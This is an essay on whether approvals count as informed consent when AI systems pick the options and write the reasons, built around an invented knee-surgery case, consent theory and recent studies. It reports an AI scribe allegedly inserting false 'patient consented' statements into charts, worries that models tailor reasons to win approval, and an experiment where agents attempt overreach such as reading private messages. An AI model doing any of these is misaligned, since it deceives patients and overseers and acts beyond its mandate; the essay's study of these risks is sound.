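# Human participation and informed consent when AI systems generate the reasons a person approves

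## What happens when a person approves an option for reasons an AI wrote?

Informed consent is a voluntary authorisation that a person gives with adequate information or understanding, and that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong her. Without it, for example, a surgeon's incision is an assault rather than treatment. Hospitals, public offices and firms usually look for consent in an approval, which is an act, such as a signature, a click or a vote, that someone records as a yes to a proposal. They can easily observe an approval, but it is much harder to tell whether the person gave informed consent.

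AI systems can now do much of the work that comes before a person's approval. Language models, which generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing, can help cut a long list of options to a short one and write the case for one option on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of such models in surgical consent. The philosophical question is whether a person who says yes under these conditions has consented, has taken part in the decision, or has only said yes.

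In this invented case, Ruth Adler is 63 and has a worn knee. Her hospital runs a system that screens twelve treatment plans against her file and sends two of them, a total knee replacement and a course of injections, to a tablet. Under the replacement, the system has written a paragraph explaining that the operation gives her the best chance of climbing stairs without pain and that she lives on the third floor. The injections are listed with only a name and a date. Ruth ticks the replacement, and her surgeon, Dr Lund, countersigns. Her file now has one new line: "Options reviewed, patient consented, clinician approved."

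### Four stages, one record

The case has four stages:

1. Selecting. The system cut twelve plans to two. Those two are the option set, the alternatives Ruth saw as distinct from all those that were available. Whoever or whatever decides which alternatives reach her is the option setter.
2. Writing. The system produced the supplied reasons, the considerations for the replacement that Ruth did not come up with herself.
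3. Approving. Ruth ticked and Dr Lund countersigned.
4. Recording. The hospital's software turned both acts into a line in her file.

Each stage can fail on its own, and the line in the file would be the same every time.

At the selection stage, the system might drop a supervised exercise programme, one of the ten discarded plans, because the hospital has no physiotherapist free before spring. Ruth would never know. British law is fairly exact about this stage. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died after a cardiac arrest argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. She had thought them inappropriate because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. A responsible body of medical opinion supported her, and the family lost. The judges gave the example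 of a doctor who has ten possible treatments and judges four of them reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports that judgement, the doctor need not mention the other six, but must tell the patient about all four, with the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable.

So a doctor may leave out unreasonable treatments without telling the patient, but must disclose all the reasonable ones. If five of Ruth's twelve plans were reasonable, three that she should have seen are missing from her tablet. The court's test also applies to a view that a doctor has taken. Perhaps no doctor took any view of the ten plans that the system discarded, and the judges had no such case before them.

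Selection also begins before the list of options exists. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that a system's designers must first decide what to measure, so that need becomes a predicted cost and risk becomes a probability. If "best plan" in Ruth's hospital means the one with the fewest bed-days, that definition shaped her options before any plan was ruled out.

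The writing stage can also introduce faults. The paragraph about stairs may be false if, say, Ruth's building has a lift. It may be true but one-sided, leaving out the months of recovery. Or it may be true and fair but unrelated to why the replacement ranked first. Under the standard in *McCulloch*, the text on the tablet already falls short if injections are a reasonable alternative, because it doesn't mention their merits or risks.

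At the approval stage, Ruth may tick without reading, or because she thinks refusing will lose her a place in the queue. (Separate experiments study how often people approve things inattentively.) Dr Lund may be on his fortieth countersignature of the afternoon. In El Observador's *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits* (2026), Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, describes similar pressure to use Abridge, an AI tool that records appointments and drafts the clinical notes. She said that managers often recommended the tool to colleagues who faced discipline over late paperwork, and she called that choice coercive. Her account gives one side of a workplace dispute. Still, a clinician who agrees because she fears for her job leaves the same record as one who agrees because she likes the software.

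*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that if a machine funnels a user toward a decision, the user's consent is not meaningful, however well informed she is. This claim seems too broad, since every recommendation steers people, and a good doctor's recommendation steers them quite hard. The claim needs to explain which kinds of steering take the decision away from the person, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

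An AI tool may also record consent that a patient never gave. KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025) covers a proposed class action in San Diego over the same tool. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he discovered the recording of his July appointment only when he read his medical notes. According to the complaint, Abridge automatically inserted statements into charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even where the patient says this never happened. Sharp declined to comment on the allegations.

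### Three roles for one click

The same tap on the same tablet may record consent, review or participation. Ruth's tick is consent to something that others will do to her own body, while Dr Lund's countersignature is a review of a decision about somebody else. Suppose the hospital also asks its staff and a panel of patients, including Ruth, to vote on whether to keep the screening system, and the system drafts the proposal. Ruth's vote is participation, because she takes part in the decision so that her own judgement can change its outcome.

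Ruth's consent and Dr Lund's signature need different standards because they serve different purposes. Consent waives a claim that belongs to Ruth. She may refuse the operation for a poor reason or for no reason, and her refusal stands. Her consent depends on whether she was free and understood enough, and theories of consent differ over how much is enough. Dr Lund doesn't have the same freedom, because he owes Ruth a competent check. However free and informed he felt, his signature has value only if he had the evidence in front of him, would have noticed a missing plan, and was prepared to send the proposal back.

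Ruth's vote on the screening system differs from her decision about her knee, which isn't subject to anyone else's vote. The panel can outvote her on the system without wronging her, provided that her vote counted and she had a chance to object or to propose something else.

The differences also show up when people change their minds. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, notes that participants in nearly all research studies can revoke their consent at any time. Ruth can likewise call off her operation on the morning it is scheduled, but she usually cannot take back a vote after the count. If Dr Lund spots a mistake after signing, he has a duty to correct it, not just a right to withdraw.

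One role cannot stand in for another. A hospital should not answer a question about Ruth's consent by pointing to Dr Lund's countersignature, or treat her consent as evidence that anyone checked the plan. Ji finds something similar in research on human oversight of AI, which usually studies the judge, physician or caseworker who operates the system and pays less attention to whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

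### Reasons for the act, reasons for acting, reasons given afterwards

Philosophers use "reason" for several things, and the supplied reasons on Ruth's tablet could be any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) begins by distinguishing normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks, and a normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor may instead introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, though the tax may still be a good one. In Ruth's case, being able to climb her stairs again may well justify the operation, but her motivating reason was that Dr Lund seemed sure.

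The encyclopedia distinguishes reasons that explain an action from reasons that favour it and reasons that motivate it. In Shakespeare's Othello, Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains why he kills her. Ruth would be in a milder version of this position if her building had a lift. She would be acting on a consideration that is not a fact, and an explanation of her tick would have to mention the system that gave her the belief.

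Even a true belief may not be enough for a person to act on a fact. If someone leaves for an appointment at five because a stopped clock happens to show five, then on one view he is lucky, and the actual time did not guide him. If the system prints the sentence about stairs for every knee patient, whatever their file contains, Ruth's belief about her stairs could be true by the same kind of luck. Philosophers dispute whether acting on a fact requires knowing it, so this worry about her tick remains unsettled.

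Then there are the reasons people give after they have settled on an answer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a woman, Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change where she should have had a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and quickly finds that the newspaper seller is careless and has sold her wet papers anyway. In rationalization, as they define it, something with little bearing on whether a conclusion is true makes a person favour it, and then biases her search for a justification. They offer two tests:

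- If those justifications had not been available, would she have stayed about as confident, finding others or giving up on justifying it?
- If she had not had the preference, would she have found those justifications insufficient?

Answering yes to either suggests rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis use the tests to diagnose rationalization, not to define it, because even a biased thinker sometimes finds a good argument.

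The first test also applies to the tablet. If someone deletes the stairs from Ruth's file and runs the system again, and it still ranks the replacement first but now gives a paragraph about sleeping better, the stairs were probably not the reason for the ranking. It is doubtful whether the system rationalizes in the full sense, because the definition requires someone who accepts the justification with at least minimal sincerity. But we can test whether the text reflects the basis for the selection without settling that question. Ruth may also be rationalizing if she approves the replacement because she is tired and tells her daughter that evening that she did it because of the stairs.

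*Rationalization is rational* argues that reasons produced after an act may serve a function. Habits, instincts and norms influence what people do alongside explicit reasoning, and a person who constructs reasons for an act and then adopts them may transfer information from one of these processes to another. This defence works best when the act already carried some information about the person. It is less clear what Ruth would learn about herself from a paragraph she didn't write.

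### Why the grounds can stay hidden

A selection process is opaque when the person who approves its result cannot inspect the actual reasons for that result. Secrecy, complexity or missing records can cause this, and each calls for a different remedy.

Consent can also be uninformed because someone withholds information. Kaiser's mental health clinicians must obtain consent before they use Abridge. In the article that El Observador carried, several of them say the consent process leaves out how long recordings are stored, where, and who has access, partly because Kaiser has not told the clinicians either. Marcucci-Morris said management's answer was "We are compliant. That's it." National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a proposed class action against another American provider, Allegheny Health Network. The complaint, also unproven, alleges that patients were told an AI tool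 would be used but not that their conversations would go to Abridge's developer, which could keep them for commercial purposes.

Complexity can prevent even a candid researcher from fully explaining an algorithm to a participant. Kane gives the example of studies that predict mental health outcomes from smartphone data such as location, call logs and screen time. How the algorithm gets from a person's call log to a prediction is still mostly a "black box".

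Some records are missing because nobody kept them, although someone could have. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* recommends that hospitals document patients' interactions with language models, so that the information the models gave can be traced. This would preserve the paragraph Ruth read, but the hospital would also have to log the selection stage to preserve the ten plans she never saw and why the system dropped them.

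*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends telling patients in plain words, in their own language, that a computer system and not a clinician analysed their data, that it works from patterns in data, and that they have a right to request human review. It recommends a spoken sentence from a health worker over a long technical form that achieves disclosure "in name only". This seems like the right remedy for secrecy about whether a system was involved. It does little about complexity or missing records, and human review will help only if the reviewer can see more than the patient could.

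### The case that nothing is new

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AI has much to do with it. Doctors have always ruled out most possible treatments before telling the patient about any. The UK Supreme Court accepted this practice, partly to avoid bombarding patients with information and partly so that doctors don't have to present treatments they consider inappropriate. Civil servants give a minister three options and recommend one. Lawyers draft both a settlement and the letter advising the client to sign it.

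The sceptic can also describe a case like Ruth's without a computer. A surgeon forgets about exercise programmes, hands over a leaflet about knee replacements and gets a signature in a corridor, and a secretary files the form. The surgeon's explanation of why he passed over exercise may also be no more faithful than the paragraph on the tablet. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that rationalization is common among philosophers and scientists in their own fields, and find little reason to think that intelligence or expertise protects against it. Their subject is moral and philosophical reasoning, but it would be odd if surgeons were exempt.

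AI might even improve informed consent. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* notes that the same surgeon can disclose risks very differently from one consultation to the next, and that language models could standardise the core information. Good consent practice already relies on written materials and conversations with several clinicians, so on this view the models extend existing support.

The objection is right that any standard Ruth's tick fails merely because someone else chose the options and wrote the reasons would also condemn much of ordinary medicine, law and government. But the problem is still real, even if it is old. The court in *McCulloch* was applying limits that the law had already put on people who set options for others, and those limits exist because selecting and drafting give power to whoever does them. The sceptic can fairly demand that anyone who sees a new problem name the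 difference that makes it new.

People have claimed three such differences, one of which is scale. A surgeon who overlooks exercise programmes affects only his own patients, whereas a filter that overlooks them affects everyone whose hospital uses it. Ji writes of false appearances of choice at "unprecedented scale and intensity". According to the complaint against Sharp, as reported by KPBS, the hospital may have recorded more than 100,000 patients during one rollout.

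A language model can also tailor its explanation to the individual, adjusting it in real time to what a patient asks and seems to understand, whereas a leaflet is the same for every patient. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* counts this as a benefit. The worry is that a model could also tailor its reasons to get a particular patient to tick the consent box.

The last is training on approval, in which developers adjust a model according to which of its outputs people accept. The claim is that if they did this with patients' ticks, the system would increasingly write paragraphs that get ticks, whether or not the reasons in them were good, even if nobody intended this. A surgeon also learns over twenty years which phrases get a signature, so the claim has to be that training does this faster, more thoroughly, or with fewer restraints.

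## What must be true before an approval counts as informed consent?

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally gives a professional permission to carry out a proposal, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The second is effective consent, which a patient gives whenever the procedure satisfies the institution's rules. A hospital's consent records are mostly evidence of effective consent.

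A person can authorise something autonomously without giving effective consent, or give effective consent without authorising it autonomously. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, Carol, a nineteen-year-old student, agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister Martie after a car accident. She talks it over with the transplant team and her friends, and she has expected for years that this might happen. But the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her furious parents sue. Carol authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective.

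Ruth Adler, who ticked "knee replacement" on her hospital's tablet, may be in the opposite position. Suppose the hospital's rules require the patient to see two options and tick one, and require a clinician to countersign. Ruth's tick satisfies the rules, but she may have believed that Dr Lund had already decided and that the tick only confirmed she had reached the end of the screen. Faden and Beauchamp would call this mere assent. They compare it to a child submitting to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. To authorise the operation, Ruth would have to use her right over her own body to give the surgeon a right to act, take on some responsibility for what follows, and understand that she was doing so.

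*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* addresses the complaint that informed consent is a legal fiction, because the law treats anyone who gives legally valid consent as having acted autonomously, whether or not she did. The article argues that effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation, even though Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between the two seems to avoid the complaint by allowing a rule about procedure to claim nothing about autonomy. If that's right, Ruth's hospital can't defend its record just by pointing to the procedure and replying that it only ever claimed to have effective consent.

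The gap shows up in formal work too. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper on coordination among many agents, proposes that a decision has authorisation when

$$\sum_i s_i c_i \ge \theta \sum_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the stake that person $i$ has in the decision, $c_i$ is 1 if she consented and 0 if she didn't, and $\theta$ is the share of the total stake that must consent. The axiom itself is the case $\theta = 1$, where everyone with a stake has to agree. If Ruth is the only person with a stake in her knee, the stakes cancel and the condition becomes $c = 1$. So the formula takes as its input the very thing we wanted to find out.

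Farzulla acknowledges that the indicator can record a verified act of authorisation but gives the same value to enthusiastic endorsement, reluctant acceptance, and consent given because every option was unacceptable. Farzulla also separates authorisation from control. Default rules and power over the agenda are evidence of who can select an outcome, but not evidence that the people affected agreed to it.

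### Disclosure, competence and voluntariness

Writers on consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. Faden and Beauchamp accept this as a list of what hospitals and courts look for, but reject it as a definition.

Disclosure, for instance, isn't strictly necessary. A doctor who needs an operation she knows well could give informed consent to it without anyone telling her anything. Courts and hospitals put disclosure first because they can require it of professionals and check afterwards that it happened. But for most patients, including Ruth, disclosure is the main source of what they know.

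Competence is mainly a gatekeeping test that identifies whom it is appropriate to ask for consent. Someone who fails the legal test may still be able to authorise some things, as Carol's case illustrates. Passing the test also reveals little about a particular act of approval, since Ruth is competent but may still have ticked the box without reading.

For Faden and Beauchamp, consent is voluntary only if it is substantially free of control by others. Threats and manipulation can both defeat voluntariness, although philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and whether someone can manipulate with true statements. Faden and Beauchamp say it is "a matter of indifference" where or how the proposal originates, so the patient need not have come up with the plan or reasoned her way to it with her doctor. On their account, it is no objection to Ruth's consent that a machine wrote the case for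 her operation. An objection would have to show that she misunderstood the proposal, that somebody controlled her, or that she never authorised it.

### How much must a patient understand?

Most of the recent argument is about comprehension. Codes of research ethics and most scholars who have analysed the concept accept what Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021) calls the standard view. On this view, a researcher must disclose certain facts because the participant must understand them for her consent to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* presents a demanding version as typical, in which the patient receives full disclosures and fully understands them. On a more charitable reading, the codes require an adequate grasp of each item, such as knowing roughly how large and how likely the most common and most serious harms are.

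Research participants often fall short even of that. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey by Joffe and colleagues (2001) of American cancer patients in clinical trials. In the survey, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

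If the standard view is correct, many of these trials went ahead without valid consent, yet hardly anyone has called for a halt. Even experts hesitate to apply the view. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) convened a panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. A third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after review and retesting. Yet for each of several facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who did not understand it. Dougherty (2020) describes the dilemma in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*: if patients must understand what doctors disclose to them, malpractice is widespread, but if no feasible reform would ensure that they understand it, requiring them to would rule out valuable treatment and research.

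Millum and Bromwich respond with a pair of cases meant to show that the standard view is false. A trial drug has four risks, A, B, C and D.

- In Case 1, the researcher knows only about A and B, and her ignorance isn't negligent. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks.
- In Case 2, she also knows about C. She discloses A and B, adds that there may be unknown risks, and keeps quiet about C.

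The participant understands the same things in both cases and is equally badly placed to protect his interests. But his consent seems valid in Case 1 and invalid in Case 2. His understanding can't explain the difference, so something about the researcher's conduct must.

A defender of the standard view could say that the participant in Case 2 did not understand something the researcher should have disclosed. Millum and Bromwich ask why that should matter. The natural explanation is that people need to understand the relevant facts to protect their interests, but Case 1 shows that someone can validly consent without knowing about a relevant risk.

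Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure and understanding have separate grounds. The duty to disclose is meant to prevent a kind of illegitimate control. The person asking for consent must share any information she has if she has reason to think it relevant to the decision and could reasonably be expected to share it. The person consenting needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Sreenivasan (2003) had also argued for separating the two requirements, but Millum and Bromwich reject his account of what each contains.

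Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to move the other way. She argues that to assess whether a patient agreed to an intervention we need to know what the patient understood, so the physician's duty should include making sure the patient understands the risks, benefits and alternatives. She would put less weight on technical disclosure requirements, partly to address inequalities in the consent process. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a doctor could have a duty to make sure Ruth understands the recovery period even if Ruth's failure to understand it would not make the operation an assault.

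The pair of cases seems to show that withholding a fact is a separate wrong from leaving someone ignorant. But the three-part requirement may be more demanding than it looks, because what a person must understand depends on how we describe what they are consenting to. Suppose Ruth consents to "a knee replacement" believing that it is a keyhole procedure and that she will walk home afterwards. If we say she has not understood what she is consenting to, we have put some of the risks and burdens back into the description of the act.

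A third approach starts with the exchange between the two parties. Manson and O'Neill (2007) treat consent as a communicative transaction, in which one person proposes something and the other waives a particular claim against it. They ask whether the doctor spoke intelligibly, accurately and in a way that the patient could assess, and they object to picturing information as a parcel that a doctor hands to a patient. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, also analyse shared understanding as successful communication. On their account, it is the overlap between what the speaker conveyed and what the listener took the speaker to convey.

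### When a language model does the explaining

These theories have different implications for Ruth's tablet. On the standard view, the model improves consent if patients understand more after using it than after talking to a doctor.

Millum and Bromwich's account raises a harder problem, because it depends on what the person asking for consent knows. Suppose the system dropped the exercise programme because no physiotherapist was free, and Dr Lund didn't know. His knowledge can't be all that counts, because then this would resemble Case 1, and the hospital could protect the validity of consent by keeping its surgeons ignorant. A better reading is that the hospital is the party asking for consent, so its managers' knowledge counts too. The condition that the ignorance must not be negligent also helps, since a hospital that bought a filter and never asked how it worked would have trouble meeting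 it.

On a communicative account, a problem arises if Ruth and Dr Lund are not part of the same conversation. Suppose Ruth asks the model a question, and it replies that surgeons replace only part of the joint when they can. She ticks the box on that basis, but Dr Lund never reads the exchange and believes she has agreed to a total replacement. They may then share only the understanding that she has agreed to some operation on her knee.

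Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, ask how researchers might use language models to seek consent for clinical trials. Consent to a trial normally involves a written information sheet and a conversation with a researcher. They consider using a model to supplement this process, replace the sheet, replace the conversation, replace both, or work in some hybrid of these. US research ethics committees, called institutional review boards, scrutinise the written documents but largely leave the conversation to the researcher. Replacing the sheet would therefore remove text that a board had approved in advance, which replacing only the conversation would not do.

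They also suggest safeguards against false or incomplete answers. The model could draw its answers from a database of study documents the board has approved, and it could run on a platform that presents every required item at least once, whatever the participant asks. The researchers would remain as accountable as if they had sought consent in person. However, a language model doesn't pick up the non-verbal cues that might reveal confusion or reluctance.

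*Empowering Patient Autonomy* argues that relying on a machine need not stop a patient from deciding for herself. A sensible house buyer talks to the estate agent but also looks at property websites, asks relatives who have bought homes, and pays a lawyer. On the "scaffolded" view of autonomy, which Wilkinson and Levy developed, supports like these are part of what makes a decision autonomous. A language model could be another such support, and might help a patient work out what a vague value such as independence implies for a choice between two treatments.

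The article proposes a four-phase process. The patient first discusses her goals with a physician. She then talks to the model at home for as long as she likes. The model writes a report of her questions, concerns and any apparent gaps in her understanding. Finally, the physician reads the report, discusses whatever remains unclear with her and verifies her consent.

This seems like a good answer to anyone who thinks that outside help is incompatible with autonomy, but it doesn't show that any particular system is the right kind of help. An estate agent's brochure also supports a buyer's thinking, in a way, and buyers know to discount it because they know who wrote it. Ruth's tablet came without the proposal's two conversations, one beforehand about her goals and a targeted one afterwards, in which a physician would find out what she wanted and what she had misunderstood.

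In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, the law professor Jennifer Bard calls for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent from research participants in the United States. She points out that research, unlike treatment, does not aim at the participant's best interests, and that companies running drug trials are under heavy pressure to recruit. Review boards must also approve materials before participants see them, which is impossible when software adjusts its words to each person during the conversation. She imagines an avatar that takes on the voice and manner of whoever a given participant would find most persuasive, perhaps a prominent scientist or a film star.

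Allen and colleagues reply that human researchers also persuade people, with vivid imagery and emotional language, and that nobody monitors how persuasive they are. Their rule of thumb is that a model should be no more or less persuasive than a human consent process. They think developers could standardise a model's persuasiveness and researchers could monitor it by reading transcripts.

That reply addresses accuracy better than persuasion. A reviewer can catch a false statement by reading one transcript, but would have to compare groups of participants to find out whether tailored wording made people more likely to enrol. Allen and colleagues concede that other factors, such as easier access to information, also affect enrolment rates. Bard's argument, however, is limited to systems that adapt in order to persuade, so a simpler program with a fixed set of approved answers would avoid her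 main objection. Allen and colleagues accept that such a program may be easier to get past a review board, though less engaging for participants.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment on public opinion with 376 people in the UK. Each read about Robin, a patient who needs gallbladder surgery, and then read a transcript of Robin's consent conversation. Everyone read the same transcript, which GPT-4 had written, but the researchers told 124 people that Robin was talking to the treating surgeon, 131 that it was a junior doctor, and 121 that it was an AI app called Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the consent before operating.

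| | Treating surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that the consent was valid | 86% | 89% | 63% |
| Strongly agreed that they would be satisfied with the process | 89% | 82% | 45% |
| Median support for suing over a disclosed complication (0 to 100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Median support for suing over an undisclosed complication (0 to 100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most people accepted the AI-led consent, since another 25% somewhat agreed that it was valid. But they rated it clearly lower than either human version, even though the words were the same. The versions differed in more than the label, since Robin had either ten minutes with a human on the morning of surgery or two weeks of access to the app. The extra time should have favoured the app, which makes its lower rating, if anything, more striking. Failing to disclose a complication affected people's support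 for suing far more than who had led the conversation.

The survey measures whether people regard a consent as valid, not whether it is valid. The participants never used the app, and they read a decent transcript. A hospital can use their answers to judge how patients may react, but not whether its patients understand what they sign.

### Must the patient know that a system chose the options?

If Dr Lund explains the replacement perfectly but never mentions the software, has he left out something Ruth was entitled to know? *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) examines a similar case in American law. An AI system analyses a patient's record and recommends prostate surgery. His doctor then recommends surgery over active surveillance without telling him about the system. Cohen's best reading of existing law is that the doctor generally would not be liable.

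His reasoning is that doctors draw on many things they never mention, including half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients. A doctor who listed them all would strike most patients as odd. If AI is one more input of this kind, she need not mention it, whether the state asks what a reasonable doctor would disclose or what a reasonable patient would find material. (American states divide roughly evenly between these standards.)

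Cohen then looks for analogies that would lead to a different result. A patient would surely want to know if a doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, and an opaque system might seem similar, because the doctor can't explain how it works. But doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings and trials they know little about, relying on the regulator's approval. He suggests that the deciding factor is whether the doctor has good reason to believe the system is reliable.

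Two other analogies are closer to Ruth's case. Courts have found that informed consent was violated when a surgeon other than the one agreed on operated without the patient's knowledge. By analogy, the case for disclosing an AI's role gets stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts its recommendation. Courts have also required doctors to disclose conflicts of interest. In 1990, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient about any research or financial interest that is unrelated to the patient's health and could affect the doctor's judgement. A hospital that uses AI to reduce costs seems to have a somewhat similar conflict, though Cohen warns that claims about cost-cutting have had little success in court.

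Ruth's hospital may have both problems. The system discarded ten of the twelve plans before Dr Lund saw any, so at that stage it replaced his judgement altogether. If it ranked plans by bed-days, the ranking served an interest other than Ruth's health.

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn that asking a patient to consent to a tool doesn't make its use permissible if the doctor has good reason to think it is faulty. Consent suits choices that depend on a patient's own preferences, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy. They distinguish these choices from features of the clinic that apply to everyone, such as an automated alert for patients at high risk of sepsis. The alert has to meet standards of safety, effectiveness and fairness whatever any individual patient agrees to, and the chatbot has to meet them too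 before a clinic may offer it.

This suggests that a notice reading "AI helped to prepare your options" would be of little use to Ruth, because she can't assess the system or learn from the notice which options were left out. The statement "We left out supervised exercise because no physiotherapist is free before spring" would be more useful, because she might then wait until spring or pay for a physiotherapist herself. The grounds for the selection are material when they would give her a reason to choose differently, whether an AI system or a clerk made the selection.

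### Consenting to the process instead

A defender of the hospital might say that these requirements are too demanding for a single tick. People often let others make decisions for them. If Ruth agreed in advance to let the system choose, she consented to the process and does not need to understand or approve each result.

Advance consent is possible in principle. Faden and Beauchamp say that a person may authorise narrowly, for one carefully described procedure, or broadly, for anything within general guidelines. They also allow that a patient could autonomously authorise her physician to make all her treatment decisions, though they expect this to be uncommon.

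One difficulty is scope. A person consents to an act under some description. Suppose Ruth agreed that the system may "choose the most suitable treatment". She presumably meant the most suitable for her. If the hospital measures suitability in bed-days, its choices fall outside what she agreed to, although the words on the form cover them. To give a broad authorisation that holds, she would need to know roughly which treatments it includes, what the system is trying to achieve, and who can overrule it. She would also need a real alternative. Spector-Bagdady and London describe "front-door consent", where a patient must accept a long list of general terms or go without care at that clinic. A delegation buried in terms like those wouldn't show much about what she wanted. (Inferring the delegation from her silence would be weaker still, unless she had a proper opportunity to object.)

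If Ruth's authorisation stays in force for years, her right to withdraw it should too, but she can only use that right if she notices that a decision is coming. She can cancel an injection the system books for Tuesday, but she has no way to notice when it removes exercise from her list. Advance consent is therefore hardest to revoke at the selection stage, where the hospital most needs it as a defence.

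A further problem arises if the system also argued for the delegation. Suppose Ruth agreed to let it choose after reading its message about how much time and worry this saves patients. We doubted her approval of the operation because the system had selected the options and written the reasons. The hospital answered that she had approved the process, but the system wrote the reasons for that approval too, so the same doubt applies. The hospital could point to an earlier approval, such as her acceptance of the terms when she registered, but we could again ask who wrote the reasons for it.

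The regress ends if some approval in the chain meets the conditions for consent without depending on an earlier approval for its authority. This is possible even when a machine made the proposal, since on Faden and Beauchamp's account the origin of a proposal doesn't matter. Ruth would have to understand that she was handing over the choice, be free to keep it, and have some idea of what she might lose. She would be more likely to see the possible losses if someone other than the system argued against delegating. This approval deserves some care because a mistake in it affects every decision the system later makes for her.

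Bard notes that participants in federally regulated research in the United States cannot waive their right to protection, so a prospective participant could not agree in advance to let software unduly influence her.

### An experiment with advance rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people settle decisions in advance when they get the chance. The preregistered experiment studied the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails and making purchases on a person's behalf. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were "overreach", meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying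 a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Yan compared three designs:

- In the approval group (34 people), participants allowed or denied every action.
- In the automatic review group (44 people), a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant.
- In the policy group (35 people), participants first wrote standing rules. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information) they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

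The policy group blocked the least overreach, about 40%, even though its members had set their own limits. The approval group blocked 60% and the automatic review group 54%. After statistical adjustment, the policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

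The rules explain part of this. Participants in the policy group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. So most overreach actions prompted a question during the day, and participants approved 133 of those 199 actions (67%). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants in the other groups approved 40% and 46% when they faced the same seven actions.

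Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so we don't know why people who had written their own rules said yes more often. The groups are also hard to compare, because people in the policy group saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Perhaps writing a policy made them feel the important protection was already in place. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference.

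Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Overreach means the action was outside the assigned task, and a person may be happy for an agent to do something extra. When the system asked 31 participants in the policy group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed, and it is hard to see the harm in that. Other approvals are more worrying. The policy group approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. In 56 cases, participants had said before the task that the agent should never take a particular action, but their rule for its category was "ask". They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

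The result also calls for caution because participants had no real money or data at stake and the study lasted one simulated day. Yan recruited some later participants for the policy group alone, which weakens the randomisation. The original randomised sample showed a similar gap of 25.0 points between the policy and approval groups, but its policy group had only 16 people. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

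Still, the experiment suggests that advance consent won't do much to reduce reliance on individual approvals. Given the chance to decide in advance, most of these participants chose "ask", which postpones the decision. That may be reasonable, since the "never" rules that people did write led the system to block 11 actions that the day's tasks required, and someone who can't foresee the cases has good grounds for wanting to see them first. But each "ask" produces another approval, which again raises the question of whether the person understood it and meant it.

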